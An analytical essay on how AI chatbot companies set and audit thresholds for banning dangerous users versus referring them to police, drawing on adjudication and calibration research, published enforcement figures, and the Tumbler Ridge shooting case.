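A company might also decline to refer a dangerous user because it thinks people are entitled to confide in a chatbot. Cheon and colleagues develop this view in detail, starting from the principle that a company should use conversations only to provide answers and must justify any other use. They set conditions for referral based partly on three sets of American rules that allow disclosure to prevent harm: the HIPAA health privacy rules, the Stored Communications Act's emergency exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

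| Condition | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is serious and threatens life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| The harm is about to occur | Presumptive | All three, in some form |
| It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | California's rules |
| The decision rests on facts in the conversation | Required | All three |
| A person reviews the case, and the company has published the deciding factors | Required | Their own proposal |
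| The police hear only about risks to others, not about self-harm | Recommended | Their own proposal |
| The company passes on only the necessary information and discloses its types | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish its author | Recommended | Rules on addiction treatment records |
| The company publishes its criteria and procedures in advance | Required | HIPAA |
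| The company tells the user once the danger has passed | Recommended | Their own proposal |

They think nothing can justify a referral that lacks a required condition. If a presumptive condition is missing, only a narrow exception that the company has published in advance can justify the referral. A referral that lacks a recommended condition may still be right, but it protects the user less.

The argument for requiring imminence is that referring someone who is about to act is more likely to prevent harm and less likely to rest on speculation. Without that requirement, a company starts reporting people for what they might do rather than for plans they have revealed. Cheon and colleagues would handle most other users who cause concern with warnings, account restrictions and suggestions of counselling.

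All three sets of rules demand imminence in some form. It is treated as a presumption rather than a required condition because an absolute rule would miss someone who has obtained a weapon but hasn't settled on a date. The exception applies when there is concrete evidence of means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed both an intent to attack and a realistic possibility of carrying it out. Another reason given for the exception is Tumbler Ridge, where suspending the account didn't prevent the attack.

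Even with this exception, the limit allows some harm that referrals would prevent. Suppose 100 users each have a 5% chance of attacking someone in the coming year, with no sign that any of them will act soon or has begun to prepare. The deployer bans them all and refers none. On average, five will attack. In the running example, a referral prevents 28% of an attack's harm beyond what a ban prevents, so following the limit allows as much additional harm as 1.4 attacks, or 1,400,000 units. It also avoids reporting about 95 harmless people to the police, which would cause 465,500 units of harm.

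A company that would keep the limit given these figures might think a wrongful referral is at least three times as harmful as the example assumes. The test applies as usual to that claim about harm. Or the company might hold that people have a right not to be reported for what they might do, however the total harms compare. Asking what it would do if the feared attack were a hundred times as deadly can show which view it holds. If it would then call the police, it was weighing the loss of privacy against the harm from an attack.

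A strict limit settles only the cases it covers. A company that never reports distant dangers still has to decide how likely an imminent attack must be before it reports one, and that threshold has to be consistent with its thresholds for refusals and bans.

Two of the conditions could justify more referrals, because they make a wrongful one less harmful. One is sending the police a short excerpt instead of the whole chat history, and the other is requiring a judge's approval before anyone uses the excerpt to punish the user. If together they halved the extra harm from 4,900 units to 2,450, the referral threshold would fall from 1.72% to 0.87%. That is below the running example's ban threshold of 0.98%, so there would no longer be a reason to ban a user without also referring them.

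### Setting the stages together

A referral starts a process that other people finish. *Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2013) analyses legal processes in which someone decides at each stage whether to end the case or spend more to learn about it. It finds that the best rule at any stage depends on the rules at all the others. If a later stage is too lenient, it may be best to make an earlier one stricter, but a later stage that is too strict doesn't necessarily justify making the earlier one more lenient, because that might only mean spending money on cases that will end anyway.

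In the running example for a deployer, suppose that 900 of the 4,900 units of harm from a wrongful referral come from handing over a harmless user's chats and 4,000 from the police visit. If the police follow up only one referral in ten, chosen at random, the expected harm of a wrongful referral falls to 1,300 units and the expected benefit of a warranted one falls to 28,000, so the referral threshold rises from 1.72% to 4.4%. If the police instead drop nine in ten referrals of harmless users but pursue every dangerous one, the benefit stays at 280,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. The police drop most referrals of harmless users in both cases, but the first threshold is almost ten times the second.

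Kaplow argues that, contrary to what many lawyers assume, the standard of proof need not rise from one stage of a case to the next, because less expense remains at each later stage. It can make sense to require stronger evidence to hold a trial than to find against the defendant once the trial is over.

Suppose a deployer refers nobody without an in-depth investigation, which takes 11,200 units in staff time and intrusion and nearly always settles whether the user is dangerous. Since a warranted referral prevents 280,000 units of harm, an investigation is worth starting only if the chance that the user is dangerous is above about 4%. A user at 3% is banned without an investigation. Another user starts at 6%, and the investigation unusually leaves him at 2%. The deployer should refer him, because the investigation is already done and 2% is above the 1.72% threshold for referral. These decisions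 are consistent, because referring the user at 3% would first require an investigation that takes another 11,200 units. But they would look contradictory to an outsider, who would see a referral at 2% and only a ban at 3%.

Kaplow also finds that when a legal process exists to deter, the best rules don't aim at any particular probability that the defendant did wrong, which is a deeper problem for anyone who reads thresholds as probabilities. The choice of rule depends on how each would affect people who are still deciding what to do, including harmless people it might deter from something useful. *Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017), the formal version of his analysis, adds that the best rule for early stages differs in kind from the best rule for the last one.

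For example, a deployer might find that 2% of users who ask detailed questions about poisons are dangerous, as are 2% of users who share revenge fantasies about named colleagues. Frequent referrals over poisons could stop toxicology students from asking questions they need answered, while referrals over revenge fantasies might discourage little of value. It would then be consistent for the deployer to refer only the second group, even though the risk is the same, because referring the first would do more harm.

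Kaplow finds the analysis much simpler when a decision regulates future conduct, as with licences, merger approvals and many injunctions, because it then closely resembles a doctor's decision about whether to order a test. The threshold formula therefore suits a ban or referral meant to stop a particular person from attacking someone. Many decisions serve both this purpose and deterrence, and Kaplow would add the two sets of effects together. A deployer that cites deterrence to explain an odd pair of thresholds should therefore be able to say whose behaviour it expects to change and how those people would learn what the deployer does.

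## Checking the thresholds against enforcement records

A deployer produces data on how many users it bans, how many it refers, and what those users do afterwards. An outsider with this data can check a threshold without relying on the deployer's account of it.

### The volume check

The simplest check is to multiply the number of people a deployer acted against by the threshold for that step. If the deployer's estimates are calibrated, at least that many of those people would have done harm if nobody had intervened.

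In the running example, the deployer bans users at a 0.98% chance of an attack within 30 days and refers everyone above 1.72%. If it bans 10,000 users for fear of violence, it should expect at least 98 attackers among them. If it refers none of those users, it should expect no more than 172.

Suppose the company knows of only three attacks, far fewer than its estimates imply. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The estimates may have been about thirty times too high, or reviewers may have been estimating the likelihood of something else, such as any violence at any time in the user's life. It's also possible that most of the attacks happened but the company heard of only about one in 32. That is believable if "attack" includes a shove in a car park, but very hard to believe if it means a killing.

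The company can say that its bans prevented the other 95 attacks only if it uses the same assumption to set its ban threshold. The running example assumes that a ban prevents 2% of the harm, or about two attacks in 98, but bans would have to prevent 97% to explain the gap. A ban would then provide 960,000 more units of benefit than a refusal, instead of 10,000 more, and the ban threshold should be about 0.01%.

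A failed check can show how much harm the bans did. If the company hears of half of all attacks, about six of the 10,000 users attacked someone, a rate of 0.06%. Compared with refusing alone, the bans did about 990,000 units of harm to harmless users and prevented about 60,000, for a net harm of about 930,000 units, nearly as much as one attack.

Too many attacks would also be a bad sign. If 400 of the 10,000 attacked someone, their average risk was 4%, and the company should have referred many of them.

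### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The last two rows here are calculated from them.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Overturns per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

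With the running example's ban threshold, 11.4 million bans would imply at least 112,000 attackers in half a year. That figure is absurdly high because most of these bans probably had nothing to do with violence. Anthropic's total combines bans for breaking its usage policy, its consumer or commercial terms, and its rule against use from countries it doesn't serve. It can also include a thousand bans for a single spammer. If one ban in 1,000 was for violence, the threshold would imply about 110 attackers; if one in 100 was, about 1,100. Outsiders have no basis for choosing between these rates.

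The eightfold rise in bans is just as hard to interpret, because Anthropic might have lowered a threshold, gained users, detected more misuse, or faced a wave of fake accounts. Appeals rose almost as fast as bans, which suggests that not all of the additional banned accounts were throwaways, though spammers can automate appeals too.

Anthropic already gives a more useful breakdown for child safety. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known abuse images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The remaining 254 are in no category. A match with a known image leaves less doubt than a classifier's judgement, so readers can tell roughly how sure the company was. They can't easily compare the total with the previous one, which counted 5,005 pieces of content rather than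 reports.

### What an overturn rate measures

An overturn rate measures how often a company reverses a ban when the user appeals. Anthropic's rate tripled between the two periods. The company may have become less careful in banning users or more lenient in reviewing appeals. It may also have issued more bans that are easy to reverse, such as bans on travellers who can prove where they live. Some appeals decided in one period will also concern bans from the period before.

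The rate is weak evidence of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals mean that, by Anthropic's own later judgement, at least 0.37% of all bans were mistakes. The total would be about 1.2 million if users who never appealed had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, but there is no good reason to expect the two groups to be alike. Innocent users have more reason to appeal, though less if they can use another chatbot.

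Reviewers of appeals may also check whether a user broke a rule, while the threshold concerns whether the user would attack someone. In the running example, more than 98% of the users whom the deployer only bans would never have attacked anyone, yet the overturn rate could be zero if they all broke a rule and reviewers check only that.

### OpenAI's referrals

OpenAI publishes less about its enforcement. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 child-safety reports, but it does not list bans, appeals or police referrals. The figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter comes from a separate post in October, and is at least seven times the number of emergency requests governments made to OpenAI in the previous six months.

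In the volume check, the expected number of violent users depends heavily on what "credible" means. If OpenAI refers users at a 5% chance of violence, its 200 referrals should include at least 10 people who would otherwise have hurt someone, compared with at least 150 if it refers at 75%. Counting attacks won't settle which figure is closer to OpenAI's actual threshold, because referrals are meant to prevent attacks, but police findings would help. If police found a weapon, a written plan or other signs of preparation in only 15 of the 200 cases, it would be hard to defend the claim that the threshold is 75%.

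OpenAI hasn't published that. As Rijo points out, the post doesn't give the number of arrests, the countries involved, the figure for any earlier quarter, or how many users the cases came from. It says that "these referrals" are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet. They must have arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so he can't be one of the 200. His lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed and not ChatGPT's replies, which would make it harder to judge how serious he was.

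OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including bans or a breakdown of referrals. Under a new step described in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI may pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of that account's chats over violence. If pauses replace some bans, the number of bans will fall even if OpenAI is as worried about those users as before.

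### The outcomes that enforcement hides

If police visit a user after a referral and he never attacks anyone, nobody learns whether he would have attacked without the visit. A ban leaves less unknown, because the user can still attack, but the deployer can no longer read what he writes. The users the deployer left alone aren't a valid comparison group for the ones it referred, because it didn't choose whom to refer at random.

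Researchers who study bail have the same problem. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, explains that if judges also rely on information missing from the records, jailed and released defendants are not random samples of the same population. One solution is to study courts that assign cases at random to judges who differ in leniency.

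A deployer could do this with its reviewers, for example by randomly assigning 10,000 flagged cases to a strict reviewer and another 10,000 to a lenient one.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred | 300 | 100 |
| Attacks by users not referred | 30 | 36 |

Because the cases were assigned at random, each reviewer should have received about the same number of people who would have attacked. The lenient reviewer received at least 36, and at most 136 if all 100 people she referred would have attacked. The strict reviewer received 30, plus any among the 300 people he referred. So between 6 and 106 of those 300 would have attacked, or 2% to 35%. Without the lenient reviewer's cases for comparison, the range would have been 0% to 100%.

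Even 2% is above the running example's referral threshold, so on average his referrals were worth making. With so few attacks, though, a difference of six could easily be luck, so a real deployer would need many more cases. It would also have to find out what happened to the users it didn't refer. But it wouldn't have to leave anyone alone as an experiment, because each reviewer would decide as usual.

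### Choices that no beliefs could justify

An outsider who knows the outcomes can test the decisions without knowing what the reviewers believed. Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, studied someone who updates beliefs correctly and picks the best action given what she has noticed, however little that is. They showed that such a person can never do better by taking some other action B every time she would have taken action A.

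Suppose a deployer can ban users or also refer them, and later learns who was dangerous:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Only banned | 180 | 8,820 | 2% |

Let b be the extra benefit of a referral and c the extra harm of a false alarm. If the referrals were worth making as a group, 10b must be at least 990c, so b is at least 99 times c. If banning the others without referring them was right for them as a group, 180b must be at most 8,820c, so b is at most 49 times c. No positive values of b and c meet both conditions. Secret evidence can't explain this, because reviewers who used it well would have referred a more dangerous group than the one they only banned. In general, some positive values will fit whenever the share of dangerous people is at least as high among those referred as among those only banned.

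This test does not depend on the company's own estimates, which the order test compares. A reviewer can fail it even if she says nothing about her reasons.

People can pass the test even if they see badly. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, applied it to an experiment in which people looked at 100 red and blue balls and guessed whether 49 or 51 were red. When a right answer earned little, they were right only 67% of the time. They still passed, because each answer was right more often than it was wrong.

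The test is harder to pass when one outcome is much more common. In an early draft, Caplin and Martin (2011) consider a choice between two options, one of which holds the better prize 80% of the time. Someone who picks that option in 70% of the rounds when it is better, and in 30% when it is worse, clearly has some information about which option is better. But she fails, because when she picks the other option she is more likely to be wrong (24% of all rounds) than right (14%), and she would do better to pick the usual winner every time. A reviewer who is good at spotting dangerous users can fail in the same way if such users are rare and she gives her impressions too much weight.

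When a deployer makes decisions over several weeks, a critic has to judge each one by what the deployer knew at the time. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) extends the test to sequences of actions and compares them only with plans consistent with the order of events. A critic therefore can't fault a deployer's decision in March for ignoring a message the user sent in April.

### Mistakes by bail judges

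Caplin and Martin's test requires the outcome of every case. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a version for records that lack some outcomes because of the decisions made. It applies this version to pretrial release decisions by New York City judges, where the risk is that the defendant will fail to appear in court.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the study in detail. They looked at the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases between November 2008 and November 2013. The test had three steps:

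1. They trained a model on defendants released by other judges, and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten groups by predicted risk.
2. For each group, they recorded how often the released defendants missed court. They then used the most lenient judges to work out the highest rate at which the jailed ones could have missed it, much as in the example of the two reviewers.
3. They looked for a misranking, in which released defendants in one group missed court more often than jailed defendants in another could have.

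A judge who misranks defendants by risk could do better by jailing more of the riskier ones and fewer of the safer ones, whatever she thinks of jail. After a correction for running many tests, at least 20% of the judges (five of the 25) failed the test for this mistake when a judge's view of the costs could vary with a defendant's race and age. Eight failed when it could vary with race and whether the charge was a felony. When the outcome was either missing court or a new arrest, at least 64% failed.

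The judges who failed treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too similarly. All of their largest errors involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and no judge failed when the test covered only defendants in the middle of the risk range. If a deployer's reviewers resemble these judges, an audit that samples only borderline cases would miss the reviewers' largest errors.

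The test can find a mistake only if it limits which costs the judge may have in mind. In the working paper, Rambachan (2022) proves that any set of decisions passes if costs may depend on every recorded fact about a defendant and the jailed defendants could have been riskier than those released. Any set also passes if there is no limit on what the outcomes of jailed defendants could have been. Rising thresholds present the same difficulty, because some set of costs will always fit them. A deployer may reasonably say that a false alarm harms a teenager more than an adult, but if it says that the harm also depends on the user's slang, time zone and message length, no record could show that its decisions were mistaken.

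Records can also be wrong or incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports a manual check of a sample of seemingly inexplicable decisions by judges in Harris County, Texas. Every case was explained by a data error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked. An outsider who finds a ban that seems inexplicable should therefore ask for the file before accusing anyone.

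### When a score is right at one threshold and wrong at another

A deployer that uses one score for bans and referrals has to check its calibration near both thresholds. Suppose it goes back to old cases, from before it referred anyone, and finds out what every user did:

| Estimated chance of an attack | Users | Expected attacks | Actual attacks | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 210 | 1.05% |
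| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 4% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 5 | 10% |
| All | 21,050 | 280 | 255 | 1.2% |

The total of 255 attacks is close to the 280 expected, but it mostly tests the score near 1%, because nearly all the users are in the first row. If the deployer bans at a score of 1% and refers at 60%, its bans work as intended, but its referrals start at a true risk of about 10%. It therefore gives the harm of a mistaken referral far less weight than it believes.

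This error is most likely to go unnoticed at high scores, because few users get them and a referral prevents anyone from seeing what the user would have done otherwise. An average for the whole system should therefore come with separate figures for users just above each threshold.

Taggart and colleagues offer a way to score forecasts at several thresholds at once. For a service that sorts cases by the likelihood of one event, each threshold t adds a penalty of t for every false alarm and 1 − t for every miss. A deployer that bans at 10% and refers at 60%, and gives both thresholds equal weight, would score its reviewers like this:

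| Response | User was harmless | User was dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 |
| Ban | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Refer | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0 |

A reviewer who thinks a user has a 30% chance of attacking expects a penalty of 0.39 for doing nothing, 0.19 for banning him and 0.49 for referring him. Banning him has the lowest expected penalty and is also the right action under the thresholds. If the deployer cares more about getting referrals right, it can give the referral threshold more weight without changing what a reviewer should do.

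Taggart and colleagues also tested warnings of heavy rain at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. Both an automated forecast and one edited by meteorologists triggered a warning when the chance of heavy rain passed 25%. Their overall scores were almost the same, but the automated system missed 296 of the 524 cases of heavy rain and gave 205 false alarms, while the meteorologists missed 178 and gave 531. The meteorologists tended to overestimate the risk and would have scored best by warning at 34%, while the automated system tended to underestimate it and would have scored best at 16%. Two teams of reviewers could follow the same written threshold and differ as much in their misses and false alarms.

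### Recovering an unstated cost ratio

If a service has never stated its threshold, we may be able to infer it from its errors. Taggart and colleagues show that the ratio of false alarms to misses can be a very misleading measure of how the service weighs them, especially when the event is rare. Equal numbers of each do not necessarily mean that the service is equally concerned about both.

The number of errors depends on how many cases fall on each side of the threshold, as well as on where the threshold is. The smoke alarm's owner set the threshold at 20%, and the alarm called the fire brigade for 24 false alarms and failed to call for 24 fires. Those equal counts would wrongly suggest that the owner considers the two errors equally bad and set the threshold at 50%.

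A better method comes from signal detection theory, the study of how signals are separated from noise. It assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width. The alarm made a call in 40% of fires and 2.5% of burnt-toast cases, which shows where the threshold falls on each curve. At that point, the curve for fires is about 6.6 times as high as the curve for toast, so a fire is about 6.6 times as likely as burnt toast to produce a reading there. Multiplying this ratio by the base odds of a fire, 40 to 960, gives odds of 0.275, or a threshold of about 22%.

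This is close to 20%, but the alarm's records can't show the threshold that precisely. The alarm gives only three estimates, so any threshold between 10% and 40% would have produced the same calls. For the rain forecasts, the method gave 25% for the automated system and 11% for the meteorologists, though Taggart and colleagues think both figures may be too low by 5 to 10 points.

A deployer that kept such records could learn how it weighs mistakes in practice, even if its managers never discussed it. But the method needs the number of misses, and few deployers know how many of the users they dismissed went on to hurt someone. Anyone who counts only the attacks reported in newspapers will underestimate the misses and the base rate, and so put the threshold too low.

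### Thresholds that move with the workload

A threshold can also change because the staff are busy. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat the flagging threshold as something to tune to the number of false alarms people have time to review. A deployer that tunes its threshold this way will flag a smaller share of chats if its traffic grows faster than its staff.

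This isn't necessarily inconsistent. When there is a queue, reading one user's chats delays the review of another's, but that matters only for the decision to open a case. Once a reviewer has read the case and put the risk at 3%, the length of the queue hardly affects the harm of a police visit or the benefit of preventing an attack. A deployer that refers users at 3% on quiet days and only bans them on busy ones has failed the order test.

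An outsider might suspect this if flags rise sharply while referrals stay flat. To confirm it, someone inside the company would have to compare the estimates for users referred on quiet days with those for users referred on busy days. Tired reviewers may also judge less accurately, so changes in the estimates themselves could contribute to the problem. In the experiment with the balls, accuracy rose from 67% to 75% as the reward for a right answer grew, which shows that how carefully people look can depend on what they gain.

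Performance measures can also move thresholds. Many forecasters use a measure that divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. Taggart and colleagues note that the probability above which a warning improves this score depends on the forecaster's own record. A reviewer with 60 correct referrals, 40 misses and 100 false alarms would score best by referring cases above 23%. A weaker reviewer, with 20 correct referrals, 80 misses and 100 false alarms, would score best by referring cases above 9%. A company using this measure would therefore encourage its weaker reviewers to call the police at lower probabilities.

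Fear of reversals has the opposite effect. Using the rain data, Taggart and colleagues treated withdrawing an early warning as 15 times as bad as failing to give one early. The best threshold for early warnings was then 35% or 40%, depending on the forecast, while the threshold for ordinary warnings was kept at 25%. A company that fears headlines about overturned bans may likewise require more certainty before banning anyone, or become slower to admit mistakes.

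### Figures a deployer should publish

Most of these checks fail for lack of a few numbers that a deployer either has or could collect. For each half-year, it should publish:

1. The event that each step responds to, with its time limit, and any change since the last edition.
2. Bans by ground, with violence, child safety, fraud, spam and location kept apart, and the number of people as well as accounts.
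3. The number of users at each level of estimated risk, and how many of them it refused, paused, banned or referred.
4. Known attacks by users in each of those groups, including users whom reviewers dismissed, and how the company looked for them.
5. Referrals by country and type of threat, and what followed, such as no action, a visit, an arrest or a charge.
6. Appeals and overturns by ground, counted against the bans they concern, with the reason for each reversal.
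7. The result of a second review of randomly chosen bans, whether or not the user appealed.
8. Weekly numbers of flags and completed reviews, the average wait, and the score needed to reach a human.
9. How the company assigns cases to reviewers, and how much their referral rates differ.

Some of the groups will be small enough to identify people, so the company may have to give ranges or combine countries. The fourth and fifth items also depend on what the police are willing to tell it. The company can produce the seventh without anyone else's cooperation, and it would provide an estimate that 398,000 appeals can't. If fresh reviewers rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen violence bans and reversed 100, the company could say with reasonable confidence that they would reverse between 8% and 12% of all such bans.

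## Working through a ban without a police report

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter than about any other ban without a police referral, although much of this comes from press reports and untested legal claims.

Over several days in June 2025, she described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated systems flagged her conversations more than once, according to Owen and Hayes, and the company's staff reviewed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the police. Management declined. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer it to the police because, as O'Leary later put it, the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

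On 10 February 2026 the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI afterwards found her second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. British Columbia sued the company in September, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December an American judge ordered the chat logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*).

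### What the ban implied about the user

Suppose both decisions depended on the chance that she would attack someone. Then by banning her without calling the police, OpenAI committed to an estimate inside its ban-only range. The narrower that range was, the more we learn about the estimate. The first row below is the running example, in which a ban prevents 2% of an attack's harm and a referral prevents 30%. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

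| Assumption | Ban from | Refer from |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.98% | 1.72% |
| A ban prevents 1.6% of the harm | 1.62% | 1.70% |
| A wrongful referral does 50,000 units of harm instead of 5,000 | 0.98% | 15.1% |
| A referral prevents 5% of the harm | 0.98% | 14.0% |
| The attack is ten times as harmful | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| A referral prevents all of the harm | Never a ban alone | 0.50% |

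The second row probably gives the most realistic estimate of how much a ban can do to prevent a shooting. Closing an account doesn't take away anyone's gun, and this user opened another account. But nobody can tell a 1.62% risk from a 1.70% risk by reading chats. A company that accepted that row's figures would almost never have grounds to ban someone for fear of a shooting without also calling the police.

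The range can stay wide even if the ban achieves little, provided police visits do a lot of harm. Combining the changes in the second and third rows gives a range from 1.62% to 14.9%. So OpenAI could have believed the ban would achieve little and still have had a coherent reason not to refer her.

The last row assumes that a call to the police is certain to stop an attack. On that assumption, the deployer should refer users from 0.5%, no user belongs in a ban-only range, and the common reaction that anyone dangerous enough to ban is dangerous enough to report is right. British Columbia's lawsuit makes a similar but weaker claim, that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

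The decision has three possible explanations. OpenAI may have banned her for breaking a rule and made the referral decision about a different event. It may have thought that mistaken referrals do great harm. Or its two decisions may have contradicted each other.

### A ban for breaking the rules

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI closed the account after detecting a violation of its usage policy. The staff who reviewed it had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* likewise reports that the company removed the account solely for policy violations. Reviewers could have been 95% sure of a violation while putting the chance of an attack at 0.1%, so we can't infer from the ban how dangerous they thought she was.

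Some of OpenAI's other statements fit this explanation less well. The systems that found the account look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the company investigated uses that raised concerns about possible violent intentions. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* describes an email in which OpenAI said the activity fell short of the "higher threshold" for a referral. The word "higher" suggests that the company placed both steps on one scale of danger, but a single word is weak evidence, and it may be the newspaper's own.

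The nature of the violation matters too. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported that OpenAI closed the account because she had asked about mass killings at a real shopping mall. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine didn't disclose its sources. Plenty of harmless people write violent fiction, so reviewers may have had to form some view of whether she meant her scenarios before treating them as a violation.

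OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether it also banned users who wrote similar things but seemed harmless. Knowing this would help show whether it was enforcing a rule or managing risk.

Even if the company banned the user only for breaking a rule, it still has to justify separately its decision not to report the user to the police. It must have thought either that an attack was very unlikely or that a mistaken police visit would do considerable harm.

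### The harm of a mistaken police visit

ARY News quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's concern about the distress that overly broad referrals could cause. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page seeking victims' families as clients for the law firm, cites an OpenAI statement to the Globe and Mail about the distress to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That concern was relevant here because, according to the judge's ruling, the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health.

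Privacy also matters. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI lets "strangers" at other companies review millions of private conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces lawsuits for reporting too little. Referrals take up police time as well, and officers visiting a harmless teenager can't respond to someone else's emergency.

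How much harm would a mistaken visit have to do? In the running example, a referral prevents 28% of an attack's harm beyond what a ban prevents. At probability p, not referring is right only if a wrongful referral does at least

0.28 × p/(1 − p)

of the harm of the attack. Take an attack that kills eight people, and count only the deaths. If OpenAI put the chance of such an attack at 1%, it was treating 44 wrongful referrals as at least as bad as one death. If it put the chance at 5%, eight or nine wrongful referrals were as bad as a death, and at 20%, two were.

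Distress alone can hardly justify the 20% figure, and it probably can't justify the 5% figure either. Most police visits upset people without injuring them, though some go terribly wrong. The explanation is much more plausible if OpenAI's estimate was well below 1%. At 0.1%, it requires about 450 wrongful referrals to be as bad as one death, which many people could accept.

OpenAI may also have counted harm to itself among the harms of a false alarm. Plaintiffs in lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the company's global affairs team, led by a political strategist, blocked recommendations to alert the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, the company's thresholds could still be coherent, because a consistency test accepts any nonzero harm from a false alarm, including embarrassment.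 But the public defence would then have given the wrong reason, because the company would have been protecting its image rather than sparing a teenager distress.

### Looking for a contradiction

Nothing published by early December 2026 proves that the ban and the referral decision contradicted each other. The disagreement among employees doesn't prove it, because those who wanted to call the police may have thought an attack was more likely than their managers did, or may have agreed on the risk but worried less about an unnecessary police visit. The decisions would contradict each other if OpenAI had used the employees' higher estimate to justify the ban and the managers' lower estimate of the same event to justify not calling the police.

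OpenAI would also have failed the order test if, in the spring of 2025, it had reported another user whom it considered less likely to attack anyone, with similar harm at stake.

The decision is harder to check because accounts of the referral criteria differ. The Decoder describes the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", The Standard as a "credible or imminent plan" for such harm, and O'Leary as "credible and imminent planning". A user with a serious plan but no date would meet only The Standard's version. If a user might become violent without planning to, only The Decoder's version could apply. These differences may just reflect loose paraphrasing by journalists and spokespeople, but a court would need the text that managers used in June 2025.

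OpenAI had just closed the account, so it can't explain its silence by saying it was waiting for more messages, unless it knew it could usually recognise banned users who returned.

The law doesn't easily explain the lack of a police report either. The judge who ordered the release of the logs found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the law neither barred OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge user to the police nor required it to, OpenAI chose the threshold itself. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, blames Parliament for leaving companies without clear rules on what to do after they detect danger.

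On the available evidence, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI issued the ban because a rule had been broken, but thought an imminent attack was unlikely. That evidence is mostly OpenAI's own statements, all made after the shooting, so internal messages from June 2025 could easily overturn this explanation.

### Judging the estimate by the attack

The shooting does not by itself show that OpenAI's estimate was too low. Suppose the company banned 1,000 users, each with a 1% chance of attacking someone, and referred none of them to the police. Even if the estimates were perfect, about ten users would attack. Each case would look like an obvious mistake because the public would never hear about the other 990 users.

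Whether a prediction is right also depends on its time limit. The running example concerns an attack within 30 days. She attacked more than seven months after the ban, so a prediction in June that she wouldn't attack within 30 days would have been right, but a prediction that she wouldn't attack within a year would have been wrong. OpenAI hasn't said how many days "imminent" covered.

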